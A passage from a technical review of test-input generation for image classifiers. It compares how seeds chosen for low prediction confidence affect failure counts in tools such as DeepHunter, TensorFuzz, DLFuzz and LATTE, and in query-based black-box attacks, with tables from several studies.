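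Software testers adapted the same idea to coverage. DeepXplore changes the image along a gradient that serves two aims at once, to activate neurons that no test has activated yet and to make several networks disagree. It restricts the change to a form that the tester chooses, such as small black blocks or noise in a marked region. Gupta and colleagues describe DLFuzz, from 2018, as an extension of DeepXplore. DLFuzz needs only one network, so in place of disagreement it aims for a wrong prediction. In outline, it moves the pixels to increase

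(scores of the rival classes − score of the current class) + λ × (outputs of the chosen neurons)

The first part of DLFuzz's objective pushes the 8 towards the boundary with 9, or with whichever classes come next in the ranking. The second part, weighted by λ, raises the outputs of neurons that DLFuzz selects for coverage. If λ were zero, DLFuzz would be an ordinary attack. A very large λ would make it produce mostly 8s that activate unusual neurons, and the label would change only by chance.

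How well the second part works depends on which neurons the tool picks. *Effective White-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks with Adaptive Neuron-Selection Strategy* (Lee, Cha and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool that revises its choice during the test, and reports more coverage and more adversarial inputs than earlier tools. DeepFault drops the first part and raises the outputs of neurons that were active when the network made mistakes. *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues, 2025) found that DeepFault caused a failure for 90% of seeds on CIFAR-10 but only 1% on MNIST, so using a gradient doesn't guarantee failures if it is the gradient of something other than the label.

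The seed fixes the label and the visible content here too, and more firmly, because a change of 8 grey levels is hard to see and adds little more than faint noise. The mutation can reach only the small box of images within the budget. Random noise of that size samples from the same box, but a gradient search moves toward the part where the classifier does worst.

### Realistic corruptions

Vekariya and colleagues used fog, rain, motion blur and zoom blur to approximate weather and sensor faults. Random noise and PGD perturbations, by contrast, don't look much like anything a camera records on the road.

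Simple versions of fog, blur and rain can be made by changing the seed image's pixels directly. Fog blends each pixel with white, so with 30% fog the new value is 0.7 times the old one plus 0.3 times 255. Motion blur averages each pixel with its neighbours along a line, as if the camera had moved during the exposure. Zoom blur averages several copies of the image at slightly different magnifications, and rain adds pale streaks.

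Adding 30% fog to the clear 8 leaves the white strokes at 255 but raises the black background to about 76. Nearly every pixel changes by more than 51 grey levels, so DeepHunter's rule would reject the image, even though it still obviously shows a white 8 on dark grey. This is why Vekariya and colleagues dropped pixel limits, which they consider better suited to adversarial attacks. Some limit is still needed, because nobody could read the digit in 95% fog. The natural replacement is a cap on the severity of each corruption, which the tester has to set by looking at examples.

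The right cap may differ from seed to seed. A horizontal blur over five pixels leaves the clear 8 readable if its loops are wide. In the sloppy 8, whose lower loop is almost shut, the same blur can fill the gap and leave a figure that a person might read as a 9. The seed's label may no longer be correct for such a mutant, so there is less room to blur a low-confidence seed.

Formulas of this kind produce the same fog at every distance. DeepRoad, a tool for testing self-driving software, instead uses a model trained to convert pictures from one kind of weather to another. *Provably Valid and Diverse Mutations* judges the results more realistic, but notes that the tester needs photographs from both kinds of weather and that the method fails if the two sets differ much in geometry. DeepRoad also rejects a mutant if its features, as measured by a separate network, are too far from those of the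 training data.

A corruption can change the whole appearance of a scene, so it can produce a much wider range of images than a limit on pixel changes would allow. The objects and their arrangement still match the seed, so adding fog to a street image leaves the same cars in the same places.

Strong corruptions cause failures for a large share of seeds. In Vekariya and colleagues' experiments on four datasets, an average of 77.58% of seeds led to at least one failure when the scheduling rule stopped mutating a seed after about 100 turns. The share was 64.61% with DeepHunter's scheduling rule and 6.99% with TensorFuzz's, which favours the newest mutants in the queue. The transformations were the same, so most of the seeds without a failure in the TensorFuzz runs probably lacked one because they had few turns or none, not because they were robust.

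### Changes in a latent space

A generative model learns to produce pictures like the ones in its training set. In the kind most useful here, an encoder compresses a picture into a shorter list of numbers, called its latent code, and a decoder turns a code back into a picture. Changing the code slightly and decoding it tends to vary the picture in the ways that the training pictures vary. For a digit, this might change the slant of a stroke or the size of a loop, which none of the other mutations can change as freely.

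LATTE, which Duan and colleagues introduced in June 2026, uses this to push each seed towards other classes. For the clear 8 it works as follows:

1. The encoder turns the 8 into a latent code, z_seed.
2. The tool picks one of the other nine classes at random, say 9, and then a random image of that class, called the anchor. The encoder turns it into z_anchor.
3. The tool moves part of the way from the seed to the anchor: z = z_seed + (E / 10) × (z_anchor − z_seed). The usual setting is E = 3, which is three tenths of the way.
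4. It replaces each part of the new code with the nearest entry in a codebook, a fixed list of 512 entries that the model learned in training. This keeps the code close to ones that the decoder can turn into a plausible picture.
5. The decoder produces the test image, and the classifier labels it.

The tool then repeats steps 2 to 5 with a new anchor, always starting from the original 8. Each different 9 moves the seed in a slightly different direction. The tool does not need the classifier's gradients, or even its probabilities, because the anchors alone determine the directions.

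Raising the setting E produces more failures, up to a point, but also moves the test images further from their seeds. Duan and colleagues measured this distance, which they call semantic drift, by comparing each test image with its seed using DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model. Drift is 0 when the model's vectors for the two images point in the same direction, and it grows as the directions diverge. As E went from 1 to 5, the number of failures rose and then levelled off at around E = 3 or 4, while drift kept growing, to about 0.29 on MNIST. Beyond 5 the images looked more and more like the anchor, so Duan and colleagues stopped there.

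The main experiment used 100 randomly chosen, correctly classified seeds per dataset and 10,000 tests per seed. Duan and colleagues compared LATTE with two older tools that also search a latent space. SINVAD takes small steps and checks the classifier's response after each one. Mimicry refines each candidate repeatedly to satisfy several goals at once. The table gives the average number of failures over ten runs, and the time to generate and run 10,000 tests.

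| Dataset and network | SINVAD | Mimicry | LATTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-4 | 322 (11.8 s) | 2,451 (38.3 s) | 2,982 (8.7 s) |
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 298 (11.4 s) | 2,314 (39.4 s) | 2,875 (8.4 s) |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 684 (13.5 s) | 4,287 (41.8 s) | 5,513 (9.6 s) |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 612 (13.1 s) | 4,062 (39.2 s) | 4,802 (9.1 s) |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 942 (68.4 s) | 5,614 (214.3 s) | 6,137 (53.7 s) |
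| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 815 (72.3 s) | 5,429 (198.4 s) | 6,284 (51.3 s) |

LATTE found 9% to 29% more failures than Mimicry in about a quarter of the time, not counting the time to train the generative models. It is fast because it makes each test image in a single step, so it can process large batches at once. LATTE's images also had the lowest average drift on all three datasets. On MNIST, average drift was 0.11 for LATTE, 0.13 for SINVAD and 0.16 for Mimicry, but the standard deviations were 0.05 to 0.07, so the three methods' results overlap a great deal.

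The counts are more useful for comparing the tools than for judging how often a test fails. Duan and colleagues give the budget as 10,000 tests per seed but also mention a total of 10,000, so 2,982 failures could mean that 30% of tests failed or only 0.3%. Their experiment on E adds to the doubt by reporting over 4,300 failures for LeNet-5 at E = 3, against 2,875 in the main comparison. Each tool also came with its own generative model, so part of LATTE's lead may come from a better decoder rather than a better search method.

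A decoder seldom reproduces a picture exactly. If the decoded 8 is blurrier than the original, the classifier may change its answer because of the blur rather than the anchor. A tester can check for this by decoding the seed's code without moving it, then leave out seeds whose predicted label changes.

A weak decoder can make the results meaningless. Mzoughi and colleagues ran SINVAD on ImageNet and recorded failures for 100% of the seeds, but the test images were invalid, and some were entirely black. On MNIST, they recorded failures for 89% of the seeds, whereas Duan and colleagues report 29% for the same tool on the same type of network. This gap suggests that the settings and the trained model matter at least as much as the choice of tool.

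There is a theoretical reason for the trouble with ImageNet. *Provably Valid and Diverse Mutations* considers a generator that draws on one continuous latent space for K separate classes. Since the space has no gaps and the classes do, some codes must decode to pictures that belong to no class. If the generator covers all K classes, the share of valid pictures is at most

1 / exp((D / 2L) × √(2 log K))

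where D is the smallest distance between two classes and L limits how fast the picture can change as the code changes. If D / 2L were 1, the limit would be about 12% for the ten classes of MNIST and 2.4% for the thousand of ImageNet. On photographs D is probably larger than on digits, which makes things worse. The remedy proposed there is to handle each class separately. The bound applies to codes drawn at random from the whole space, and LATTE avoids part of the problem by starting from the code of a real image and moving only three tenths of the way to another. The seed does much of the work of keeping the picture valid.

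Latent-space mutation preserves less of the seed than any of the other methods. The seed fixes the starting latent code and the intended label, but shape, texture and style can all change. The generative model's training data also limit what can appear, so the test images can't include a style of handwriting that the model never learned.

### When the choice of seed should matter most

Random noise and PGD explore the same box of images around a seed, yet they get very different distances towards the boundary. Suppose that changing any pixel of an 8 by one grey level shifts the logit gap by 0.002, up for some pixels and down for others, and that the budget is 10 grey levels per pixel. If noise moves each of the 784 pixels up or down by 10 at random, most of the shifts cancel. What is left over is typically

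0.002 × 10 × √784 = 0.56

A gradient search moves every pixel in the direction that closes the gap, so the shifts add up:

0.002 × 10 × 784 = 15.7

The sloppy 8 has a gap of 0.14, so about 40% of its noisy mutants would fail. The clear 8 has a gap of 3.9, seven times the typical shift, so fewer than one in ten billion of its noisy mutants would fail. A test with random noise therefore needs seeds like the sloppy 8 to find failures. The gradient search crosses the boundary from both seeds, with a change of less than 0.1 grey levels per pixel for the sloppy 8 and about 2.5 for the clear one.

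The slopes in this example are invented. Real slopes vary from pixel to pixel and change as the search alters the image. The advantage of the gradient search grows with the size of the image. If all the slopes are equal, the advantage is the square root of the number of pixel values, which is 28 for an MNIST digit and 388 for a 224 by 224 colour photograph. It is smaller if a few pixels have most of the slope.

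Results from real tools partly fit this picture. Mzoughi and colleagues ran each tool on ten separate sets of 100 correctly classified images per dataset. On CIFAR-10, DeepHunter's random changes produced at least one failure for 72% of seeds, but only 6% of its mutants failed. On ImageNet the figures were 34% and 2.3%. Two thirds of the ImageNet seeds therefore produced no failures, which leaves a lot of room for better seed selection. AdvGAN, which trains a second network to produce misleading perturbations, caused failures for 99% of the MNIST seeds and 84% of the CIFAR-10 seeds, but only 32% of the ImageNet seeds, so even a directed attack does not always succeed from a given seed. These experiments did not vary how the seeds were chosen, so they do not show whether low-confidence seeds would give better results.

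Even a gradient search depends on its seeds if the budget is small. At 2 grey levels per pixel, the search in the example could shift the gap by about 3.1, which is enough to change the label of the sloppy 8 but not the clear one. Seeds also matter after adversarial training, because it moves the boundary away from many images. With an ordinary network and a large budget, an attack can change the label of practically any image, but seed selection can still save time. With steps of one grey level, the sloppy 8 would need one step and the clear 8 would need three.

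Corruptions and latent-space changes fall between these extremes. Fog changes an image a lot but isn't aimed at the decision boundary, so a confident seed may still be classified correctly under fog that causes an uncertain one to be misclassified. The same is true of tools such as CoDoFuzz, or genetic algorithms, which make random changes but keep the most promising mutants. LATTE aims its changes at other classes from the start. With thousands of tests per seed, it found at least one failure for each of its 100 random seeds on all six networks, so better seeds could only have produced more failures each or led to the first failure in fewer tests.

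## Do low-confidence seeds find more failures than random ones?

On small images, low-confidence seeds usually find more failures than random ones. In the main experiment, by Zhi and colleagues (2023), they typically led to a little under three times as many failures. The gain ranged from almost nothing to tenfold, depending on the tool and the dataset. Suya, Chi and colleagues had tested a similar idea for attacks in *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (2019). They attacked the most promising seeds first and counted how many images they had to send to a classifier before it made a mistake.

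### Failure counts on four datasets

Zhi and colleagues used MNIST, CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (greyscale images of clothing in ten classes) and SVHN (house numbers photographed from the street). They used two networks for each dataset, LeNet-4 and LeNet-5 for the greyscale images and ResNet-20 and a custom network for the colour ones.

They set up seven tool configurations. DeepHunter and TensorFuzz each ran with two coverage criteria, neuron coverage (NC) and the finer KMNC, which divides each neuron's range into sections. The other three were DLFuzz, random testing (which mutates and keeps images without guidance), and their own tool, which is guided by surprise coverage. Each run lasted 5,000 rounds, except with DLFuzz, which has no setting for the number of rounds. They ran each configuration five times and averaged the results, drawing a new set of seeds each time for random selection.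 Including the experiments on coverage and retraining, they did more than 14,000 runs.

The table shows the average number of failures that DeepHunter found when guided by neuron coverage. Each starting set had 200 seeds, or 500 for SVHN. The "spread" sets contained images drawn evenly across the range of PCS values.

| Dataset | Low PCS | Spread | Random | High PCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8,455 | 7,665 | 2,424 | 2,256 |
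| Fashion-MNIST | 19,848 | 12,469 | 7,794 | 7,369 |
| SVHN | 19,590 | 4,908 | 4,863 | 3,158 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20,387 | 15,993 | 9,325 | 7,635 |

On MNIST, random seeds led to only slightly more failures than the most confident ones, probably because a random set consists mainly of digits the classifier is confident about. The spread set led to three times as many failures. On SVHN, the spread set did no better than random selection, so only the most uncertain images seem to have helped there.

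The size of the gain also depends on the tool. This table gives the number of failures from low-PCS seeds divided by the number from random seeds:

| Tool | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepHunter, NC | 3.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| DeepHunter, KMNC | 6.1 | 2.8 | 5.0 | 2.9 |
| TensorFuzz, NC | 2.0 | 1.4 | 3.7 | 1.2 |
| TensorFuzz, KMNC | 5.3 | 2.2 | 5.4 | 2.3 |
| Random testing | 9.0 | 2.6 | 7.4 | 2.8 |
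| DLFuzz | 10.0 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

Low-PCS seeds found more failures than random seeds in all 24 cases, though only 2% more for DLFuzz on CIFAR-10, and the median ratio was 2.8. The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.05) in 20 cases. Zhi and colleagues did not run the tool guided by surprise coverage with these seeds because it needed up to 12 hours for 5,000 rounds.

The significance tests are weaker evidence than their p-values suggest. Zhi and colleagues caution in *Time cost of seed selection*, on the study's website, that p-values from only five runs may be inaccurate. Each network and size also has only one low-PCS set, so its five runs differ only in the random mutations. The runs therefore show only that this one set beats five random sets on that network. The agreement across four datasets and several tools is better evidence than any single p-value.

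The choice of seeds mattered about as much as the choice of tool. On SVHN, unguided random testing found 8,317 failures from low-PCS seeds, while DeepHunter with neuron coverage found 4,863 from random seeds. On CIFAR-10 the two counts were close (9,610 and 9,325), and on Fashion-MNIST DeepHunter still found more. A researcher who compares two tools on different seeds could easily mistake the effect of the seeds for a difference between the tools, and Zhi and colleagues recommend accounting for seed selection when comparing tools.

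A seed set can yield many failures even when only some of its images are chosen for uncertainty. One mixed strategy for MNIST chose 154 seeds for coverage and 46 for low PCS and a large loss gradient. From this set, DeepHunter guided by neuron coverage found 5,891 failures, compared with 3,373 from a set chosen entirely by the finer coverage criterion. Selecting for coverage raised coverage but seldom produced as many failures as selecting for uncertainty.

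### Where the gain disappeared or reversed

The oddest result came when TensorFuzz was guided by neuron coverage on CIFAR-10. It found more failures from high-PCS seeds (21,735) than from low-PCS seeds (17,710) or random ones (14,777). The advantage of low-PCS over random seeds was not significant (p = 0.07). One of the mixed sets led to only 3,273 failures in the same setting.

The likely cause is the way TensorFuzz schedules seeds. In every round it draws one image from a shortlist of six: the five newest in the queue and one picked at random from the whole queue. About five sixths of the rounds therefore use one of the five newest images. A few mutants can dominate a run by chance, and the overall quality of the starting set matters less. Zhi and colleagues report very large variation between TensorFuzz runs. Vekariya and colleagues gave the tool thousands of seeds and found that it used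 less than 4.1% of them on SVHN and 10.3% on CIFAR-100. With 200 seeds it must have used a larger share, but it would still have returned mostly to the newest images.

Low-confidence seeds gave DLFuzz no significant gain on Fashion-MNIST, SVHN or CIFAR-10. The tool probably stops at five failures per seed, because its counts hardly ever exceed 1,000 from 200 seeds or 2,500 from 500. (A count of 3,607 in one of the later transfer tests is an exception and may be a misprint.) Random seeds already reached 84% of that limit on Fashion-MNIST, 90% on SVHN and 91% on CIFAR-10, which would have left little room for improvement. The lack of gain also fits the earlier argument that seeds matter less when the tool follows the gradient towards the boundary.

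On MNIST, DLFuzz depended on its seeds more than any other tool. It found 967 failures from the 200 least confident digits, 97 from random digits and one from the 200 most confident. When it started from confident digits, its steps evidently almost never reached the decision boundary. Seed selection can therefore help even a gradient-guided tool a great deal if that tool seldom succeeds from random seeds.

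Surprise was much less reliable than PCS for choosing seeds. On MNIST, DeepHunter with neuron coverage found 6,466 failures from the most surprising seeds and 3,020 from the least surprising. On SVHN the order reversed, with 3,278 from the most surprising and 5,382 from the least. In all six configurations tested on SVHN, the least surprising seeds led to more failures than random ones, and the most surprising led to fewer. On CIFAR-10 the direction varied by tool.

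Zhi and colleagues do not explain the reversal on SVHN. One possible reason is that an image can be unlike the training data and still lie far from any decision boundary, in a region where the network is confident. A tester cannot know in advance whether to choose seeds with high or low surprise, whereas choosing seeds with low PCS worked on all four datasets.

Overall, seeds with large loss gradients fell between low-PCS seeds and random ones. On MNIST, again with DeepHunter and neuron coverage, they led to slightly more failures than low-PCS seeds (8,583 compared with 8,455). On SVHN they led to 12,876, far more than random seeds but far fewer than low-PCS seeds. On CIFAR-10 they were barely better than random seeds in that configuration and worse in three others.

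### Known errors in the seed pool

Zhi and colleagues do not say whether they first removed the images that the network already misclassified. They describe 200 seeds as 2% of the original set, but 200 is roughly 2% of both the full 10,000 MNIST test images and the about 9,900 that would remain after filtering.

Filtering out seeds that the network already misclassifies matters much more for low-PCS sets than for random ones. When PCS is close to zero, the top probability cannot be much above 0.5, so even a well-calibrated network gets about half of such images wrong, or more. Without a filter, a low-PCS set could contain dozens of misclassified seeds, while a random set of 200 would contain about two if the network is 99% accurate. If the tool counted every misclassified mutant as a failure, these seeds would account for part of the gain.

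The results for the loss gradient make this worst case unlikely. Misclassified images tend to have large loss gradients because the network gives their correct class a low probability. A network with 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 misclassifies 1,000 of the 10,000 test images, enough to fill a set of 200. If these images had stayed in the pool and every mutant with the wrong label had counted as a failure, the large-gradient seeds should have produced far more failures than random ones on CIFAR-10. But DeepHunter found 10,216 failures from large-gradient seeds and 9,325 from random seeds.

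Zhi and colleagues may have removed misclassified images from the pool, as most researchers do, in which case the ratios need no correction. But if they kept those images and counted a failure whenever the network labeled a mutant differently from its seed, some "failures" would be mutants that the network classified correctly, and low-PCS seeds would produce an unusually large number of them.

The exact size of the gain is therefore unclear. Its direction is more certain, because Suya and colleagues used only correctly classified seeds and still found a large advantage for uncertain ones. Filtering out misclassified seeds is also easy to combine with a ranking by confidence. Guo and colleagues describe a testing tool, DLRegion, that ranks seeds by their top probability and takes the lowest first. Tao (2023) released the tool's code in *DLRegion_master* with 50 correctly classified images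 for each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, from which the tool selects its seeds.

### Time and the number of seeds

Selecting seeds takes time, but testers can make up that time quickly. Zhi and colleagues needed 20 seconds to score the pool by PCS for MNIST, 90 for SVHN and 120 for CIFAR-10. Much of that time may be overhead in their program, since Feng and colleagues ordered the MNIST test set by Gini impurity in under half a second.

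On MNIST, a run from random seeds took 2,700 seconds to find 97 failures. A run from low-PCS seeds found as many in 115 seconds, including 20 seconds to select the seeds, which is 23 times faster. This is close to a best case, since 97 is also the total DLFuzz found from random MNIST seeds, and DLFuzz on MNIST had the largest gain of any combination of tool and dataset. On SVHN, Zhi and colleagues gave each kind of seed 2,000 seconds, again including selection, and found 750 failures from random seeds and 9,900 from low-PCS seeds.

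More elaborate seed selection can take longer than the test itself. One strategy ranked seeds by PCS, loss gradient and new coverage together, and recalculated the coverage after each choice. Selection took 5,000 seconds on MNIST and 140,000 seconds (almost 39 hours) on SVHN, and in most settings the strategy found fewer failures than choosing seeds by low PCS alone.

A tester could also use more random seeds. Zhi and colleagues tried between 100 and 5,000, and with the finer coverage criterion, the number of failures did rise with the number of seeds. But no random set, with any tool, produced as many failures as DeepHunter with neuron coverage found from a few hundred low-PCS seeds. On MNIST, DeepHunter found 8,455 failures from 200 low-PCS seeds, while the paper's plots show fewer than 7,000 for every random set. On SVHN, it found 19,590 from 500 low-PCS seeds, while the plots show fewer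 than 9,000 for every random set.

The advantage of low-PCS seeds also shrinks as the starting set grows. Zhi and colleagues confirmed this on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with sets of up to 5,000 seeds, apart from one erratic TensorFuzz setting. The advantage has to shrink eventually, because the lowest-scoring 5,000 of 10,000 images include many confident ones, and a set that contains the whole pool is the same however the tester ranks the images. Selecting seeds by confidence is therefore most useful when the starting set must be small.

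In all of these totals, two failures count as separate if their images differ by even one irrelevant pixel, so the totals measure how often the tool found a wrong label, not how many distinct weaknesses it found.

### Seeds chosen on another network

Developers retrain and replace their networks, so it would be convenient if a seed set stayed useful after such changes. Zhi and colleagues tested this by using seeds with low PCS on one network to test another. The second network had either the same design but different parameters, after further training on the original data, or a different design, such as LeNet-4 instead of LeNet-5. The table again gives failures from low-PCS seeds divided by failures from random seeds, for DeepHunter with neuron coverage.

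| Network under test | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one that scored the seeds | 3.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| Same design, new parameters | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Different design | 3.2 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.5 |

The transferred seeds still found more failures than random ones in every case, though usually by a smaller margin. Many of the same images are evidently difficult for different networks. On MNIST, the advantage almost disappeared after retraining but survived a change of design. This is the opposite of what one would expect, and it has no obvious explanation.

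Known errors could have inflated these results too. Filtering the pool with the first network removes only the images which that network misclassifies. The images that LeNet-5 classifies correctly by a narrow margin are the ones that LeNet-4 might misclassify even before they are altered, and Zhi and colleagues do not mention rechecking the seeds. Since scoring takes little time, a tester with access to the new network's probabilities has little reason to reuse an old ranking. Transferred seeds are more useful when the target network is slow or expensive to query.

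### Counting queries to the classifier

A query is one image sent to a classifier for an answer. Attackers often have to reach the target over the internet, where each query may cost money and too many can give them away. Suya and colleagues therefore measured the number of queries needed to find a given number of failures. They assumed that the target returns its class probabilities and that the attacker has several substitute networks. For each seed, their attack works as follows:

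1. Run up to 100 steps of PGD against the substitutes to produce an altered image.
2. Send this image to the target. If the target misclassifies it, the attack on this seed has succeeded with one query.
3. If not, continue from the altered image with a slower attack, which estimates the target's slopes by sending it many slightly changed copies.

Suya and colleagues split the work into two phases by carrying out the first two steps on every seed before starting any slow attack. In the first phase, they ranked seeds by how many of the substitutes PGD fooled, with the most first, and broke ties by the number of steps PGD took. They tested this on 1,000 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images, 100 per class, and limited changes to about 13 grey levels per pixel. The target was adversarially trained, but the three substitutes were not. The table gives the average number of queries over five runs.

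| Failures wanted | Ordered by PGD steps | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 11.4 |
| 10 | 20.4 | 100.8 |
| 20 | 54.2 | 199.6 |
| 50 | 218.2 | 496.6 |

The ordering shortened the search for the first failure by a factor of eight, but the search for the first 50 by only about two. About 100 of the 1,000 seeds failed on a single query, so an attacker who wanted to find all of these failures would have to try nearly every seed, and the order would hardly matter.

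With adversarially trained substitutes, about 400 seeds failed on the first query. Finding the first ten failures then took 11.8 queries with the ordering, close to the minimum of ten, and 26 in random order. The ordering therefore worked better when the substitutes resembled the target, though there were also fewer queries to save.

Suya and colleagues also tried ordering the seeds by their PCS on the substitutes. They report no significant difference from ordering by the number of PGD steps, but give no figures. If this holds elsewhere, one forward pass through each substitute would be enough to rank the seeds, without the trial attack.

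The second phase has better information, because the target has by then returned its probabilities for one altered copy of each seed. For attacks that accept any wrong label, Suya and colleagues ranked the remaining seeds by

log p_y − log p_r

where p_y is the target's probability for the correct class and p_r its highest probability for any other class. As long as the target still gives the correct answer, this is the logit gap. To find ten more failures, the attack needed 1,248 queries when it began with the smallest gaps, 3,465 when it followed the substitutes' step counts, and 26,336 in random order. The target's own confidence was thus a better guide than the substitutes. The 1,248 queries probably include the 1,000 from the first phase, since the next ten failures took only 312 more.

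The gap in this test was measured on altered images rather than on the seeds themselves. Suya and colleagues also ran the slow attack without substitutes, starting from the original images. This is the most direct test of low-confidence seeds in their study. The target was the same adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network.

| Order of seeds | 10 failures | 20 failures | 50 failures | 100 failures |
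|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best order, known only afterwards | 34 | 119 | 581 | 2,002 |
| Smallest logit gap first | 1,070 | 1,170 | 1,765 | 3,502 |
| Random | 25,005 | 51,325 | 130,284 | 261,883 |

Here too, the figures for the logit gap seem to include 1,000 queries for scoring the seeds. Without those, finding the first ten failures took about 70 queries and finding the first 100 took about 2,500, close to what the best possible seed order would need. Developers who test their own network already have these scores, so the smaller figures apply to them.

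The comparison puts random order at a disadvantage because the random attacker works on each seed until the seed fails or the attacker has used 4,000 queries. About 36% of the seeds never failed, and they took up roughly 84% of all queries. An attacker who drew seeds at random but gave up sooner would use far fewer queries on them. DeepHunter's scheduler already spreads its rounds over many seeds, which may be one reason the gains in Zhi and colleagues' experiment are threefold rather than several hundredfold.

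Adversarial training probably also helped. Ngnawé and colleagues found that the logit gap tracks the distance to the decision boundary in most adversarially trained networks, and this target was adversarially trained. Zhi and colleagues did not select their networks for robustness, so the two studies together suggest that low confidence is useful with or without adversarial training.

### ImageNet and larger networks

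All the results so far come from images of 32 by 32 pixels or smaller, in ten classes. Suya and colleagues also ran a test on ImageNet, but it had only 100 seeds and a harder goal. They tried to make a network without adversarial training assign each image to the class it considered least likely. They ranked the seeds by how far that class was behind the leading one. This differs from ranking by uncertainty, because an image's top two classes can be nearly tied while the least likely class is far behind.

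When the attack started from the original images, this ranking barely helped. Finding the first failure took 32,490 queries with the ranking and 22,178 in random order. Finding ten took 257,594 with the ranking and 421,365 in random order. Suya and colleagues suspect that ImageNet networks overfit to natural images, so the scores for unaltered seeds are only weakly related to how hard those seeds are to attack.

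The two-phase attack found its first failure after 28 queries instead of 15,046 because it tried one quick query on every seed before starting any slow attack. Around three of the 100 seeds failed on that query, so trying the seeds in random order would have found the first failure after about 25 queries on average. Ordering the seeds therefore gained nothing for the first failure. On CIFAR-10, the attack found ten failures in 20 queries instead of 24,054. Quick queries in random order would have needed about 101, so the ordering accounts for only a factor of five.

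Nobody appears to have compared low-confidence seeds with random ones on ImageNet, as Zhi and colleagues did on smaller images. They left out ImageNet because they needed many runs and testing tools are slow on large networks. In more recent work, Duan and colleagues used only random seeds on ImageNet, and Vekariya and colleagues used CIFAR-100 as a stand-in for large datasets.

*AdapFuzzer* (Dan, Admodisastro and colleagues, 2026) proposes choosing seeds that differ from one another instead of uncertain ones. Zhi and colleagues had tried a simple version of this by picking images whose pixels differed as much as possible. On CIFAR-10, DeepHunter with neuron coverage found 9,493 failures from those seeds, hardly more than the 9,325 from random ones. AdapFuzzer instead compares images by features that a network has learned, which may work better.

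Choosing better seeds could save many queries on ImageNet if testers could reliably identify them. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) includes a test of Square Attack, an established method that needs only the classifier's outputs, on 1,000 random, correctly classified ImageNet images. On one network, the attack needed 221 queries per image on average, but half the images took 31 or fewer. The hardest 5% of images took 2,779 each, accounting for roughly 60% of all queries. A tester who attacked those images last, or left them out, could find most of the failures with well under half the queries. No one has yet tested whether PCS would identify those images.

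## Are the extra failures different failures?

Some of the extra failures are probably different, but nobody has measured how many. Among unaltered images, choosing those with uncertain predictions finds more kinds of error than random sampling does. However, tests generated from low-confidence seeds exercise a narrower range of the network's internal behaviour than tests from random seeds, and researchers disagree about whether that makes the failures less varied.

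Raw totals don't show whether the extra failures are different, because one seed can produce many similar failures. When Zhi and colleagues ran DeepHunter on CIFAR-10 from 200 low-PCS seeds, it found over 100 failures per seed. The 923,289 failures that Vekariya and colleagues collected on CIFAR-100 came from at most 7,400 seeds, an average of about 125 or more per seed. If a classifier gets a slightly rotated 8 wrong, it will probably also get the same 8 wrong with a little extra noise, and both would count in Zhi and colleagues' totals. They suggest counting unique root causes instead, but note that there is no reliable way to find them.

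### Counting distinct failures

The simplest remedy is to count the seeds that led to at least one failure, so that five hundred failing mutants of the sloppy 8 count once. The tester only needs to record which seed each mutant came from.

DLFuzz's results on MNIST allow a rough count of this kind. If the tool stops at five failures per seed, as its totals suggest, the 967 failures from low-PCS seeds came from at least 194 of the 200 seeds. The 97 failures from random seeds came from at most 97 seeds. So at least twice as many low-PCS seeds as random seeds produced failures, and the extra failures did not all come from the same few images.

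Counting failures by seed can overcount or undercount them. Two nearly identical 8s count as two failures, while an 8 that the classifier mistakes for a 9 after one mutation and for a 3 after another counts as one. A tester can instead count distinct pairs of correct and incorrectly predicted class, of which ten classes give 90. This separates 8-to-9 errors from 8-to-3 errors, but it counts all 8-to-9 errors as the same failure, whether the cause was a closed loop or a slanted stroke.

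Low-confidence seeds could produce many failures of the same kind. A mutant of an image with a low-confidence prediction will often end up in the runner-up class, so if most of the low-confidence digits in a pool are 4s that resemble 9s, the test will mostly find 4s misclassified as 9s.Taking the images with the lowest confidence within each class would reduce the problem. Zhi and colleagues do not break their failures down by class pair.

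A finer method groups failures by what the images look like. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, proposed these steps:

1. Run every misclassified image through VGG-16, a network trained on ImageNet, and record the outputs of one of its later layers as the image's features.
2. Add the correct class and the predicted class to the features.
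3. Compress this long list of numbers into a shorter one.
4. Group the images with HDBSCAN, a clustering method that looks for dense groups and does not need to know their number in advance.
5. Count each cluster as one fault.

In ordinary software, a fault is the mistake in the code and a failure is the wrong output it causes. A neural network has no faulty line of code, so researchers treat a cluster of similar errors as a fault. Aghababaeyan and colleagues inspected their clusters and concluded that images in the same cluster shared a cause of error. But the number of clusters depends on the features and settings used, and features learned from colour photographs may not suit handwritten digits.

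### Distinct faults among uncertain images

The clusters give the best available evidence on whether uncertainty leads to varied errors. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024), in *DeepGD*, compared ways of choosing a small number of test images for people to label. They scored each chosen set by its fault detection rate:

faults found / min(images chosen, faults in the whole dataset)

If the dataset contains four faults and ten chosen images reveal all of them, the rate is 100%. If three chosen images reveal only one fault, the rate is 33%. The table gives the rates for sets of 100 images. "Best coverage" is the highest rate among eight versions of three coverage criteria.

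| Dataset and network | Random | Best coverage | Low top probability | High Gini impurity | DeepGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-1 | 12% | 25% | 41% | 28% | 42% |
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 13% | 19% | 35% | 34% | 40% |
| Fashion-MNIST, LeNet-4 | 10% | 18% | 39% | 39% | 39% |
| SVHN, LeNet-5 | 11% | 12% | 43% | 43% | 47% |
| CIFAR-10, 12-layer network | 14% | 21% | 55% | 54% | 59% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 11% | 17% | 52% | 56% | 57% |

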